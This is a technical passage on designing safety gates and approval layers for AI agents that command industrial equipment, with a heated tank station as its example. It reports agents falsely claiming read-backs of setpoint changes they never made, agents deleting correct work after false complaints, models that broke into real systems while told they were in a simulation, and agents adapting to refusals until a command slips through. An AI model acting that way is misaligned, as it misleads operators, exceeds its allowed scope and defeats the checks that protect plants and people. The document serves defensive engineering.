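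The small numbers also depend on the trials being representative of real demands, in kind and in proportion. Each trial has to be a command that the gate should refuse, given in a realistic state of the plant. Safe commands need a separate test. Suppose that one dangerous command in 100 is dangerous only because the tank is nearly empty. A set of 29 trials then has a 75% chance of containing no such command, in which case a gate that doesn't check the tank level but is otherwise correct would pass every trial. With 299 trials, the chance is still 5%.

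Testers can add rare cases with serious consequences, as TR 5469 suggests, but they then have to reweight the results before quoting a PFD. Sending the same command 300 times to a gate with fixed rules counts as only one trial.

If a check is simple enough, engineers can test every possible input instead of relying on statistics. A rule that depends on a setpoint from 0 to 150 °C in whole degrees and a level from 0 to 100% in whole percentages has 15,251 input combinations. A computer can try them all in minutes and compare each answer with the specification. This won't catch a mistake in the specification itself, but an engineer can read and question a rule that short. Nobody can test a language model exhaustively, because there are far too many possible messages.

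The system also has to stay unchanged. The 299 successes apply only to the version of the gate's code, limits and instruments that was tested. If the gate uses a language model, they also apply only to the tested version of the model and its prompt, and a supplier could change a hosted model without the company noticing. Updating the agent could make the old trials unrepresentative even if the gate stays the same, because the new agent may send different dangerous commands.

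An agent that adapts to refusals makes the calculation unreliable even if nobody updates anything, because the calculation treats each dangerous command as an independent draw from the same mix. An agent trying to warm a tank may respond to a refusal at 90 °C by trying 89, then 88, or by rewording its justification if the gate reads one. Suppose the gate misses one dangerous command in 100 at random. The chance that at least one gets through is almost 10% over ten attempts at the same goal and 50% over 69. An agent that learns from each refusal could get one through in fewer attempts. This doesn't require bad intentions, since the agents in Joo and Kim's South Korean trial also had to discover their limits through refusals.

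One remedy is to count the whole episode as one trial, from the agent's first attempt until it succeeds or gives up. Another is to hold all further commands after a second or third refusal until a person has reviewed them. If the agent gets three attempts, a gate that misses one in 100 dangerous commands lets one through in about 3% of episodes. Limiting attempts assumes the gate can recognise a reworded request as the same request, which is easy for setpoints and harder for configurations.

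### The band below SIL 1

Most agent gates will probably be ordinary software on an ordinary computer, in or near the control system. If the tenfold limit on credit for ordinary control systems applied to them, a company could claim a PFD no lower than 0.1, just short of SIL 1. Applying this limit to a gate is an interpretation rather than established practice, but a company would need a good argument for giving a gate more credit than a control system that has been tested more.

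Duplicating the computer doesn't remove the limit. Many control systems have a hot standby, a second controller that takes over when the first one detects that it has failed. Marszal argues on the Kenexis podcast that a fault the first controller can't detect never triggers the switch. Real redundancy requires both controllers to do all the work all the time and compare their answers. Two copies of a gate could do that fairly easily, though they would share every mistake in their rules.

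Marszal also gives an example of a low-integrity layer that would suit the heater station. On many industrial heaters, the safety system shuts off the burner when the flow through the heater drops, and restarting takes a long time. Some companies therefore delay the trip, if the equipment can tolerate it, and let the control system first turn the burner down to a small flame so that the heater stays lit. At the heater station, the control system could turn the burner down when the tank got too warm. If that worked, it would save a three-hour visit, and the trip would still be there if it didn't. This layer would get a credit of at most ten, but it could prevent a lot of on-site recovery.

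Until recently, layers like these had no consensus standard of their own. The International Society of Automation's ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, published in late 2025, covers instrumented protection layers that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less and are not part of a safety instrumented system. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, the standard calls for companies to identify the functions they rely on, test them, control changes and bypasses, and document that each function will work. Angela Summers, who co-chaired the committee, says its members deliberately avoided writing another IEC 61511. Marszal says these layers don't necessarily need the calculation that verifies a SIL.

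The standard is voluntary, but investigators are likely to use it as a benchmark after an accident. A gate that reads the tank's level and blocks a setpoint seems to fit its description. For the heater station, following it might involve:

- an inventory that lists each check in the gate separately, with the accident it is supposed to prevent;
- a regular test that sends a dangerous command along the real route and confirms that nothing reaches the controller;
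- a bypass that expires by itself after an hour and shows on the operators' screens;
- a review before anyone changes a limit, even if the change is one number in a file.

None of this is difficult, but software teams tend to skip it when a rule is easy to edit. Summers has worked on cases where the function that failed was an ordinary interlock that someone had bypassed or managed poorly.

### Which parts of a gate could hold a claim

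Strictly, a SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects the danger to the device that stops it, so a company can't buy a SIL 2 gate. It could build some of the gate's functions to a SIL and the rest to a lower standard. The division in the table is an example.

| Function | Could it hold a SIL? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limit that depends on tank level, in a separate safety controller | Yes, probably SIL 1 or 2 | The rule is short and engineers can test every combination |
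| Key switch at the station that keeps power from the drain valve | Yes | It is simple hardware, and no message from the agent can turn the key |
| Check that a configuration file matches an approved copy | Possibly | The comparison is exact, but a person may have approved a bad file |
| Prediction of what a new configuration will do | No, for a language model | It has no specification that engineers can test completely |
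| Estimate of the recovery window and who is free to travel | No | It relies on road reports and staff lists that nobody maintains to a safety standard |
| Language model that reviews the agent's commands | No | It is a learned model, and the agent can adapt its wording to it |

The functions without a SIL can still be useful. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A language model that catches some bad configurations before they load is worth having if the calculation gives it no credit. The recovery estimate can prompt a technician to set off early, even if it is sometimes wrong.

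A company shouldn't build every safeguard in the first rows to a SIL either. A trip already protects against overheating, so improving it would probably reduce injuries more cheaply than a SIL-rated setpoint limit. No later layer can put the product back once the drain valve opens, so the company should spend money on the key switch first.

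## How a gate decides and releases a command

A gate can run all the right checks and still release a bad command if it runs them too early. An operator might approve a setpoint of 90 °C while the tank is full, but the tank may be nearly empty by the time the command reaches the burner. The procedure below illustrates a workable order of steps for the heater station. It combines established plant practice with published proposals for AI agents.

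```
receive command c
if c is malformed: refuse
if c is a trip: apply the trip rule and stop here
if c is a repeat: return the earlier result and stop here

identify the physical device that c will reach
read the plant state from instruments
look up the recovery record for c, this device and this state

if a limit or permissive fails: refuse and give the reason
if the record calls for approval: hold c until someone approves it
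if c has expired: refuse

recheck the limits, permissives and recovery record
release c, on condition that the controller's state is unchanged

wait for the instruments to show the effect
if they do not show it in time:
    hold further commands to this device
    find out what happened, then start recovery
```

### From request to confirmation

The agent submits a typed command, a form with fixed fields that a program can check. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a form for factories. The agent fills in the action, the equipment, the time of its decision, how long the decision stays valid and the conditions it relies on. Each condition is a simple comparison, such as "tank level above 60%", so the gate can test it again later without asking the agent.

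An agent may leave the most important condition out of a command. In one test, commands to restart a conveyor omitted the condition that nobody had paused the line, and the gate released every one of them after someone had paused it. When the operator's policy added the condition automatically, the gate blocked them all.

Plants routinely use permissives, which are conditions that must hold before equipment accepts a command. For example, a permissive may keep a burner from starting until a fan has blown fresh air through the heater. The company's engineers should write permissives for an agent too, and the agent should have no way to remove them.

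The recovery record holds the action's class, from R0 to R4, who can undo it, and how long they have. Kang and colleagues' gate finds the recovery steps before the call, so a person can inspect them before approving the call. At the heater station, the approval screen could show that recovering from a failed configuration load would take a control technician two and a half hours, and how much of the recovery window that would use.

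Power companies already use a procedure called select-before-operate, in which a control room selects a switch and then operates it. The procedure is part of IEC 61850, the standard for communication in substations. According to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*, the selection stops other devices from operating the switch in the meantime. The standard also allows direct control without a selection, but according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, direct control cannot prevent conflicts when several clients send commands at once.

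A variant with "enhanced security" also checks the result. As Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes it, the device monitors the switch's status and ends the sequence by reporting the outcome. NettedAutomation (2015) prefers the name "Control with Confirmed Feedback" because the feature has nothing to do with cybersecurity. One protection relay, described in ManualsLib's *IEC 61850 Protocol*, reports a failure if the operation doesn't finish within 30 seconds.

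A gate should copy both the reservation and the feedback. However, the reservation covers only one switch, so the rest of the plant can still change while it is held. The final message confirms that the switch moved, but doesn't show whether moving it was a good idea.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns against blindly resending a command when no confirmation arrives, because the first attempt may have worked and the retry would duplicate it. Setting the heater station to 80 °C twice is harmless, but sending "transfer two cubic metres" twice moves four. The gate should first read the level in the second tank. D'Agati and colleagues also give each command an identifier, so a repeat returns the earlier result. This helps if the agent's software restarts from a saved copy and resends a command it has no record of sending.

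*Physical AI* recommends starting recovery by checking what is still true, and says that looking again can be more useful than making another full attempt. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) calls for a limit on the number of recovery attempts because recovery can itself repeat or stall.

### A configuration load at the heater station

The times in this example are illustrative. At 10:00 on a weekday, the agent asks to load a new configuration within 30 minutes. The gate can't know whether the controller will still respond afterwards, so it plans for a repair visit and checks these permissives:

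- the file matches a copy that an engineer has approved;
- the controller has the old configuration in its own memory;
- the tank is at its normal temperature and nobody is working at the station;
- a control technician is free and the company's store has a spare controller.

All the conditions hold, and the operator approves the load at 10:20. The gate then checks them all again, because the technician may have left for another job since 10:00. It could also reserve the technician until the load is finished, much as a power company selects a switch before operating it.

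The controller then starts a five-minute timer and switches to the new configuration, which we assume it can do without putting the burner out. If the new network address is wrong, nobody can reach the controller over the network. At 10:25 the timer runs out, the controller restores the old configuration, and a minute or two later it is back on the network.

Network engineers call this kind of trial load "commit confirmed". On a router, an engineer confirms the change, but at the heater station the gate should confirm it by opening a new connection, reading back the configuration and comparing the temperature and flame readings with the earlier ones. The agent shouldn't do this, since agents in Joo and Kim's South Korean trial reported read-backs for changes they had never made.

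If the controller has still not responded by 10:30, the gate holds all other commands to it and calls the technician. Even if the burner went out at 10:20, the product would stay warm enough to pump until about 22:20, and the technician can have the station running by 13:00.

If the same request arrives at 22:00 on a −10 °C night, the gate should instead hold the load until morning. If the load disabled the controller and the burner went out, the product would be solid by 06:40, and nobody sets off before 07:00.

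The timer for automatic return catches a lost connection, but it would miss a wrong alarm limit. A configuration with that error would still reconnect and pass the gate's comparison of readings, so someone has to test the alarm. The old configuration may also no longer be safe to restore. If a technician replaced a temperature sensor that morning with one with a different range, the old configuration would misread it. Before the load, the gate should therefore check that the old configuration still suits the equipment.

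### When an approval goes stale

Even a recheck just before release can miss a change. D'Agati and colleagues describe a language-model planner that decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second to decide, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. If an operator pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the approved command could start the conveyor while the operator is working on it.

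A gate usually reads the plant's state from a database copy that lags slightly behind the controller, and the command then takes time to arrive. The gate cannot detect a pause that occurs during these delays.

To measure this, D'Agati and colleagues built a software controller that runs a scan every 10 milliseconds, each time reading its inputs, running its logic and setting its outputs. They submitted restart commands, paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later, and in some trials resumed it shortly after the pause. The table shows results from their main test setup, where the gate rechecked its copy of the state before each release.

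| What the controller checks before acting | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Whether the line is running now | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Whether the line's version number is unchanged | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The figure of 567 depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a factory. The length of the unprotected interval is more useful. On the main setup, the gate missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. The same was true from 20 to 40 milliseconds over a local wireless network, and from 160 milliseconds up to the longest delay tested over a long-distance connection. Recording the approval in the database in a single uninterruptible step didn't shorten the interval. Only a check inside the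 controller eliminated it, because the controller owns the state and acts on it in the same scan.

The last row of the table is what D'Agati and colleagues call a version-conditional command. The controller keeps a version number that increases whenever the line's state changes. If the gate reads that the line is running and the version is 57, it sends "restart if the version is still 57". The controller checks the version in the same scan in which it would restart the line. If someone has paused and resumed the line since the gate's reading, the version is now 59 and the controller rejects the command. A check of the current state alone would allow the restart because the line is running again, even though whoever paused it may have left something in it.

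The version must cover only what the command depends on. If unrelated changes also advance it, the chance that the gate refuses a valid command is about

*1 − e^(−λΔ)*

where *λ* is the rate of changes that advance the version and *Δ* is the time between reading the number and comparing it. Suppose the heater station's temperature reading changes once a minute and an approval takes 20 minutes. The chance of a refusal is then practically 100%. The version should instead advance only when a condition such as "temperature below 85 °C" becomes true or false. In the experiments, a version covering all the data in the database refused 64% of valid commands at 100 updates a second, while one that followed only the truth of the conditions refused none.

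These results come from software controllers with no physical inputs or outputs, and the zeros follow from the design. In one test program, the version number reset to zero whenever the controller restarted and could repeat after about five and a half minutes. Loading a configuration often restarts a controller, so an old approval could match a new version by accident. The version number has to persist across restarts and have a large enough range not to repeat.

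The temperature at the heater station hardly changes in 100 milliseconds, so the wait for approval matters much more. In a machine shop's records, D'Agati and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of decisions went out of date within a minute, unless the decision came at the moment a machine became idle. After an hour, 5% to 43% were out of date, depending on how the shop scheduled its work. A recheck after approval catches most of these changes. A version-conditional command is worth adding where a change within a few milliseconds could lead to an injury, for example if a technician at the burner has just switched it to local control.

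The controller can't close the gap between checking recoverability and acting, because it has no data on whether the road is open or a technician is free. The gate only ever has a copy of that information, which may be out of date. But road conditions and technicians' schedules usually change over minutes or hours, so a short deadline and a booked technician are probably enough.

A gate also has to release exactly the command that someone approved. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design for agents that run laboratory instruments. For hazardous work, a person signs a digital permission containing a code computed from the instrument, the type of action and its exact settings. If the agent changes any of these, the code no longer matches and the instrument rejects the command. Each permission works only once and expires after a set time. An agent's reservation of an instrument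 also lapses unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent can't block the instrument indefinitely.

However, the permission doesn't record the instrument's state when the person signed. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* says that an approval should not apply to different content or outlive the conditions that supported it. LAP's permission meets the first requirement, and a version number meets the second if the controller manages those conditions. A plant needs both the permission and the version number. LAP is only a specification so far, and Zhu and colleagues present no tests of it.

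### What gates have achieved in tests

Most tests of gates for language-model agents involve office or programming work. Microsoft's prototype *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) sorts actions by type. Developers label uploading a file as always irreversible, scrolling as never irreversible and clicking a button as maybe irreversible. The system asks the user about the first type, allows the second and lets a language model decide whether to ask about the third. In a plant, most useful commands would probably fall into the third type. For a command such as a setpoint change, a numerical limit is easier to test than a model's judgement.

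Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through their recoverability gate. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their gate would have stopped to ask about that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before anything that writes data. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. A stricter test of severity would have asked 1,087 times but caught nine of the 29 attacks.

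The gate caught 29 out of 29 only because it treated a web page request as a possible way to leak data after the agent had read some. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, the same as the simple rule. The labels didn't reduce the number of interruptions either. The replay used recordings, so nobody answered the questions, and it can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal.

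The best evidence that a gate can reduce damage comes from a September experiment by Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Agents received a false complaint that the correct work in front of them had caused a problem, and they could not access the facts that would settle the matter. One agent recognised that deleting a website's security certificate binding would take down its secure connection, but deleted the binding anyway.

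When given a false complaint about correct work, two models, each running in four agent programs, damaged that work in 41.89% of runs. The rate fell to 11.91% when a gate held destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. A written instruction to demand evidence did nearly as well, at 13.15%. Because every complaint was false, a gate that blocked every repair would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues say the test could be extended to justified complaints, which would show how often a gate blocks a needed repair.

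The same mistake could easily happen at the heater station. Someone might blame a new configuration for a fault elsewhere, and the agent might reload the old one. A gate should treat that reload as a new configuration load and run all the usual checks, even though it looks like an undo.

### When refusing is dangerous

If the gate refuses a setpoint change, the burner keeps following the old setpoint, which may be unsafe. For example, if the tank is overheating and the agent asks to lower the setpoint by 30 degrees, a limit of five degrees per step would block the correction. That limit makes sense for increases, but the gate should allow larger decreases and update the recovery window.

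A gate can also refuse valid commands because its time limit is too short. This happened in D'Agati and colleagues' tests when the network delay exceeded the period for which a decision stayed valid. An agent on a slow satellite link could lose control of a station this way.

One solution is to switch to a simpler controller when the agent can't be trusted. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested this on a small pendulum that balances upright and on a wheeled rover. A neural network normally controls each machine, while a separate monitor watches its state and can hand control to a basic controller that engineers understand well.

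For the pendulum, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the basic controller can reliably recover. The basic controller takes over when the index passes 1 and hands back control when it falls below 0.1. This checks whether the basic controller can recover the pendulum, but one bad command could push the pendulum well past the edge before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues note that a full guarantee would require predicting the next state. They left out this prediction because computing time was tight and their estimate of the safe region was cautious.

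The rover slows down as it nears an obstacle and stops if it gets too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

The heater station could use a similar fallback. After several refusals, the gate could set the temperature back to 80 °C and let the basic process control system hold it there until an operator has looked at the problem.

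### The trip rule

Tripping the burner needs its own rule, because a gate that held every R3 action for approval would also hold an emergency shutdown. The safety instrumented system bypasses the gate and could still trip the burner, but at this station it monitors only for high temperature. If the gas flow rises while the temperature stays the same, gas may be escaping, and the agent could detect this when the safety system doesn't.

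Both published designs make exceptions for stopping. In LAP, an emergency stop bypasses the queue, any reservation and the usual limits on what an agent may do. D'Agati and colleagues let any well-formed stop command through, even if it is old or the database is unreachable. The operating company decides which actions count as stops, so an agent can't get a restart through by calling it a stop.

A stop should also cancel earlier commands to the same equipment. D'Agati and colleagues sent a stop shortly after a restart, while the gate was still processing the restart. The restart went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without a cancellation rule, and in none of another 330 trials with one.

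Requiring approval helps protect the plant from a bad setpoint, but it makes a protective action, such as a trip, less reliable. If the agent detects a dangerous deviation nine times in ten and the operator approves the trip in time nine times in ten, the trip works 81% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

Process safety time shows how long the gate can afford to wait:

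*h < P − d − a*

Here *P* is the process safety time, *d* is the time before the agent requests the trip, *a* is the time the trip needs to take effect, and *h* is the time the gate holds the command. Suppose the tank would start venting hot product 30 minutes after a control fault. The agent notices the fault and requests the trip after 12 minutes, and hot metal keeps warming the tank for 8 minutes after the gas is off. This leaves less than 10 minutes for approval. An operator who is busy with another alarm could easily take longer. A gas leak may leave no time for approval, because any spark could ignite the gas.

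One argument for holding trips anyway is that needless ones can do damage. Suppose the agent trips the burner needlessly twice a year and a technician arrives too late one time in ten. An average of 0.2 tanks a year would solidify, 20 times the 0.01 the company has decided to tolerate. Each needless trip also means relighting the burner, which is itself risky. Nesti and colleagues faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. They kept the rover's safety zones narrow at the sides because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide.

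The company can reduce the number of solidified tanks without blocking emergency trips. The gate can call a technician as it releases the trip, so the call doesn't have to wait until someone notices that the burner is out. If this cuts the chance of a late arrival to one in 50, two needless trips a year would lead to an average of 0.04 solidified tanks a year. The company could also give the agent a command that turns the burner down to a small flame, which the agent can reverse itself. If the agent used it in most doubtful cases and sent only one needless trip every two years, the station would average 0.01 solidified tanks a year and meet the target.

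A reasonable trip rule for this station might be to release the trip at once if any reading, including the gas flow, is abnormal. If every reading is normal, the gate could alert the operator and release the trip after four minutes unless the operator cancels it. Four minutes fits within the ten available, and the burner goes out if nobody answers. This rule relies on the fact that stopping a burner removes heat. It may be unsafe for other equipment, such as a cooling pump, where stopping could cause the accident.

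### Simulated and real equipment

Companies often test agents on a simulated plant that uses the real plant's command names. Opening the simulated drain changes nothing outside the computer, so it could be R0, while opening the real one is R4. If the gate takes the class from the command's name or from a "test mode" setting, one wrong connection could let the agent empty a real tank.

AI companies have had a similar problem in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The company later disclosed a fourth case. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In a September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted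 evidence that their surroundings were real.

The tests didn't involve plant agents and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released models. Still, a gate can't rely on an agent to recognize that the equipment is real, especially if someone has told the agent it isn't.

The recovery class should therefore belong to the physical device at the end of the connection. Before looking up the class, the gate can authenticate the device using a cryptographic key stored in its hardware. A simulator would need its own key, which the real controller doesn't have, and the gate would treat anything it can't identify as real equipment. Treating a simulator as real wastes a few approvals, but the opposite mistake could spill a tank of hot product. For the drain, the key switch at the station adds protection even if the gate misidentifies the device.

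## Human approval and repair crews as protection layers

The heater station's gate depends on an operator to approve some commands before it releases them, and on a technician to drive out when a released command goes wrong. A company that wants to count either person as a protection layer can start from the rules plants already use for operators who respond to alarms.

### When a person counts as a layer

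In plant practice, an operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer if it meets several conditions. The operator needs a clear signal that the cause of the problem cannot silence. The operator also needs training and a written procedure for responding. There must be enough time for the operator to notice the alarm, decide and act, and for the plant to respond, before the process safety time runs out. The company needs test records showing that people do respond. A response that meets all these conditions usually gets a PFD of 0.1, the figure Britain's safety regulator gives as typical.

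Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with accept that they must test equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They base this on their consulting work, not a survey. They also say that the industry's 2015 guidebook on protection layers doesn't explain how, or how often, to measure the PFD of a human response. At many sites, then, the operator's PFD of 0.1 is probably a convention that nobody has checked.

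The company can check this with unannounced drills. By the same arithmetic as for a gate, 29 drills without a failure support a PFD below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If six operators each get a drill every three months, the company collects 24 results a year and needs about 15 months to reach 29. This calculation treats the operators as interchangeable, which they aren't, and each of them would have faced only about five drills.

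### How approving differs from answering an alarm

An alarm alerts the operator to something that has already gone wrong, whereas an approver has to imagine how a reasonable-looking proposal could go wrong. The table compares the two tasks at the heater station.

| Condition | Answering a high-temperature alarm | Approving a setpoint of 90 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | A reading has crossed a limit | A request arrives that looks like the last hundred |
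| Defined response | Lower the setpoint | Approve or refuse, on the operator's judgement |
| Enough time | Limited by the process safety time | Usually plenty, because most requests can wait |
| Training | Practice on known faults | Practice on plausible requests that are dangerous |
| Tested performance | Drills | Fake dangerous requests among the real ones |

Approval does better on time but worse on the signal and the response. The company could define the response more exactly, for example by telling operators to refuse 90 °C when the tank is less than half full, but a program can apply such an exact rule more reliably than a person. That leaves the approver with the cases for which nobody could write a rule, which are the hardest to train for and test.

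Approval is also less independent of the agent than it looks, because the agent often writes the explanation that the approver reads. In Joo and Kim's South Korean trial, some agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. An operator who relied on such a report would judge the next request using a false record of earlier changes.

### What approvers catch

The best recent measurements come from coding agents, which ask a programmer for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

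A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are fine. If one setpoint change in 500 is dangerous, as in the heater station example, a perfect approver would still approve 99.8% of them.

The same document reports a much more informative controlled study, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding sessions. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

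As a protection layer, these testers would have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86. An approver with that PFD would reduce the heater station's dangerous setpoint commands from two a year to about 1.7. An engineer who assumed the conventional PFD of 0.1 would expect 0.2 a year.

Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check, a language model that decides whether to block each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. This suggests that people and the model tended to miss the same commands, so an engineer shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. Multiplying them gives 9.5% of commands getting past both checks, but the actual figure was 10.4%. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few commands. It would be much larger for an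 approver who caught far more commands overall but still tended to miss the same ones as the model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the study's result, because it was explaining why it would make the automated check the default, which lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers were also working on someone else's code, with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic's analysis of real sessions gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own settings.

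The automated check is not a safe replacement for human review in a plant either. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In both documents, Anthropic still favours careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Many users also turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Process engineers would treat this as a safety function in bypass. Approving every request without reviewing it has much the same effect but leaves no record of a bypass.

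### What carries over to control rooms

Control-room operators should do better than the testers. They know the plant, they have trained for its hazards, and they may have to phone a colleague who gets hurt. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while 90 °C looks ordinary unless the operator remembers that the tank is nearly empty. Operators must also deal with alarms and phone calls. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a control room, but it is a good reason not to assume 90%.

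The effect of repetition probably does carry over. If one control room looked after 20 heater stations and approved all 1,000 setpoint changes made at each one every year, it would receive a request about every 26 minutes, day and night. A limit check can handle the setpoint changes, which would leave the control room to approve only the configuration loads, fewer than three a day.

People also seem to review plans more critically than single commands. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections were probably about taste, and none shows that a user spotted a danger. At the heater stations, the agent could present a week's configuration loads as one plan each Monday. An operator might then notice that the plan loads configurations at six stations on the coldest night, which nobody would see from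 six separate requests. The gate would still check each command against the plan.

The approval screen should also limit the agent's chance to persuade the approver. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check perform worse. People may not respond to this information as a model does, but a control room could try a similar approach by showing the instrument readings and the recovery record first, and the agent's reasons only if the operator clicks to see them.

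As users gain experience, they tend to shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small.

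Watching is closer to answering an alarm, and it works if the operator can undo the action in time. An operator who sees the tank getting too warm can lower the setpoint, but one who sees the burner go out can only call a technician. Approval is therefore most useful for commands that need on-site recovery, except emergency trips, which can't wait for approval.

A company can measure how well its operators catch dangerous requests by copying Anthropic's test. The gate would occasionally show them a fake dangerous request and discard it whatever they decided. Planting 29 fakes among the 1,000 configuration loads a year would support a PFD of 0.1 if the operators caught them all. As with a gate, the company should also count how many good requests the operators refuse. Knowing that some requests are fake also gives operators a reason to read the requests.

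### One work group, one credit

Even a well-tested approver may add nothing to the calculation, because a work group counts only once in a scenario. Some analysts try to get around this by assigning a second operator from the same team, but Bridges and colleagues say this usually fails the independence test. They blame part of the confusion on the first LOPA textbook.

The heater station illustrates the reason for the rule. An operator who has just approved a higher setpoint expects the tank to get warmer. When the high-temperature alarm sounds, the operator may take it as a sign that the change is working and wait. The mistake that let the command through therefore also weakens the response to the alarm. A colleague at the next desk probably heard the same explanation for the change and could misread the alarm in the same way.

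If the company has to choose, it should usually claim credit for the alarm, because the alarm has a measured signal and a known right answer. It can keep the approval step but give it a PFD of 1. To earn a second credit, the approval would have to come from another group, such as process engineers at head office, with their own view of the instruments. If everyone relied on the agent's summary, approvals from more departments wouldn't earn that credit. Where layers overlap like this, Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA no longer applies and the analyst needs an event tree or a fault tree, which are more detailed methods that can represent shared causes.

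### What a repair crew is worth

A repair crew acts later than the other layers, after the burner has gone out. It can keep a ten-minute reset from turning into a month of pipe work. It therefore counts as a protection layer in the scenario where the product solidifies in the tank, but not in the one where hot product injures someone.

The earlier calculation for configuration loads already gave the crew this credit by assuming a one-in-ten chance that no technician would arrive within 12 hours. That is a PFD of 0.1, and it needs the same evidence as the operator's PFD. The company has to send a crew out without warning on a winter night and time it, to show that notice, travel, access and repair fit inside the recovery window.

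A single failure leaves the repair crew plenty of time. If the crew sets off half an hour after a trip, it relights the burner 2 hours and 10 minutes after the flame went out.

The crew also has to be independent of the control room. If the crew leaves only when an operator phones, both layers fail when the operator misses the burner alarm. This is another reason for the gate to call the crew directly.

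Sending people to make repairs also exposes them to danger, so a visit that counts as recovery in one scenario counts as people in the danger area in another. Bridges and colleagues mention that the riskiest scenario for packaged boilers turned out to be lighting the burner with the operator standing in front of the furnace. They suggest moving the operator away from the front during lighting. The heater station could put its reset button behind a wall 20 metres from the burner, which would keep the check for unburned gas but move the technician away before relighting. Bridges and colleagues also cite an incident at a shift change, when two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were present to troubleshoot a problem.

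### One crew and three stations

Suppose three stations like this one are each a 90-minute drive from the depot, in different directions. At 22:00, a dip in gas pressure leads the agent to trip all three burners, and the gate releases the trips immediately because a reading is abnormal. One crew is available, and it has two people because the company doesn't let anyone work alone after dark. Driving from one station to the next takes three hours, and each reset takes ten minutes. These figures are illustrative.

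| Crew leaves | Burners relit at | Saved on a mild night (solid at 10:00) | Saved at −10 °C (solid at 06:40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:30, called by the gate | 00:10, 03:20, 06:30 | 3 | 3 |
| 00:30, after a late phone call | 02:10, 05:20, 08:30 | 3 | 2 |
| 07:00, with nobody on call | 08:40, 11:50, 15:00 | 1 | 0 |

In the best case on a cold night, the crew drives for nine hours, works for 30 minutes, and saves the last tank with ten minutes to spare. If the first burner needs an igniter from the depot, the crew can save only two tanks, whichever order it chooses.

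The number of stations one crew can save is

*N = 1 + (W − d − w − v − r) / (2v + r)*

with the fraction rounded down. As before, *W* is the recovery window, *d* the time until someone notices, *w* the wait for a crew, *v* the travel time one way and *r* the work at the burner. If the first visit alone doesn't fit in the window, *N* is zero. With half an hour for *d* and *w* together, *N* is four on a mild night and three at −10 °C. If the agent had also lowered every setpoint to 70 °C to save gas, the window on the cold night would be 6 hours and 10 minutes and *N* would be two. The agent would have cut the crew's capacity by a third without sending a single command that looked dangerous.

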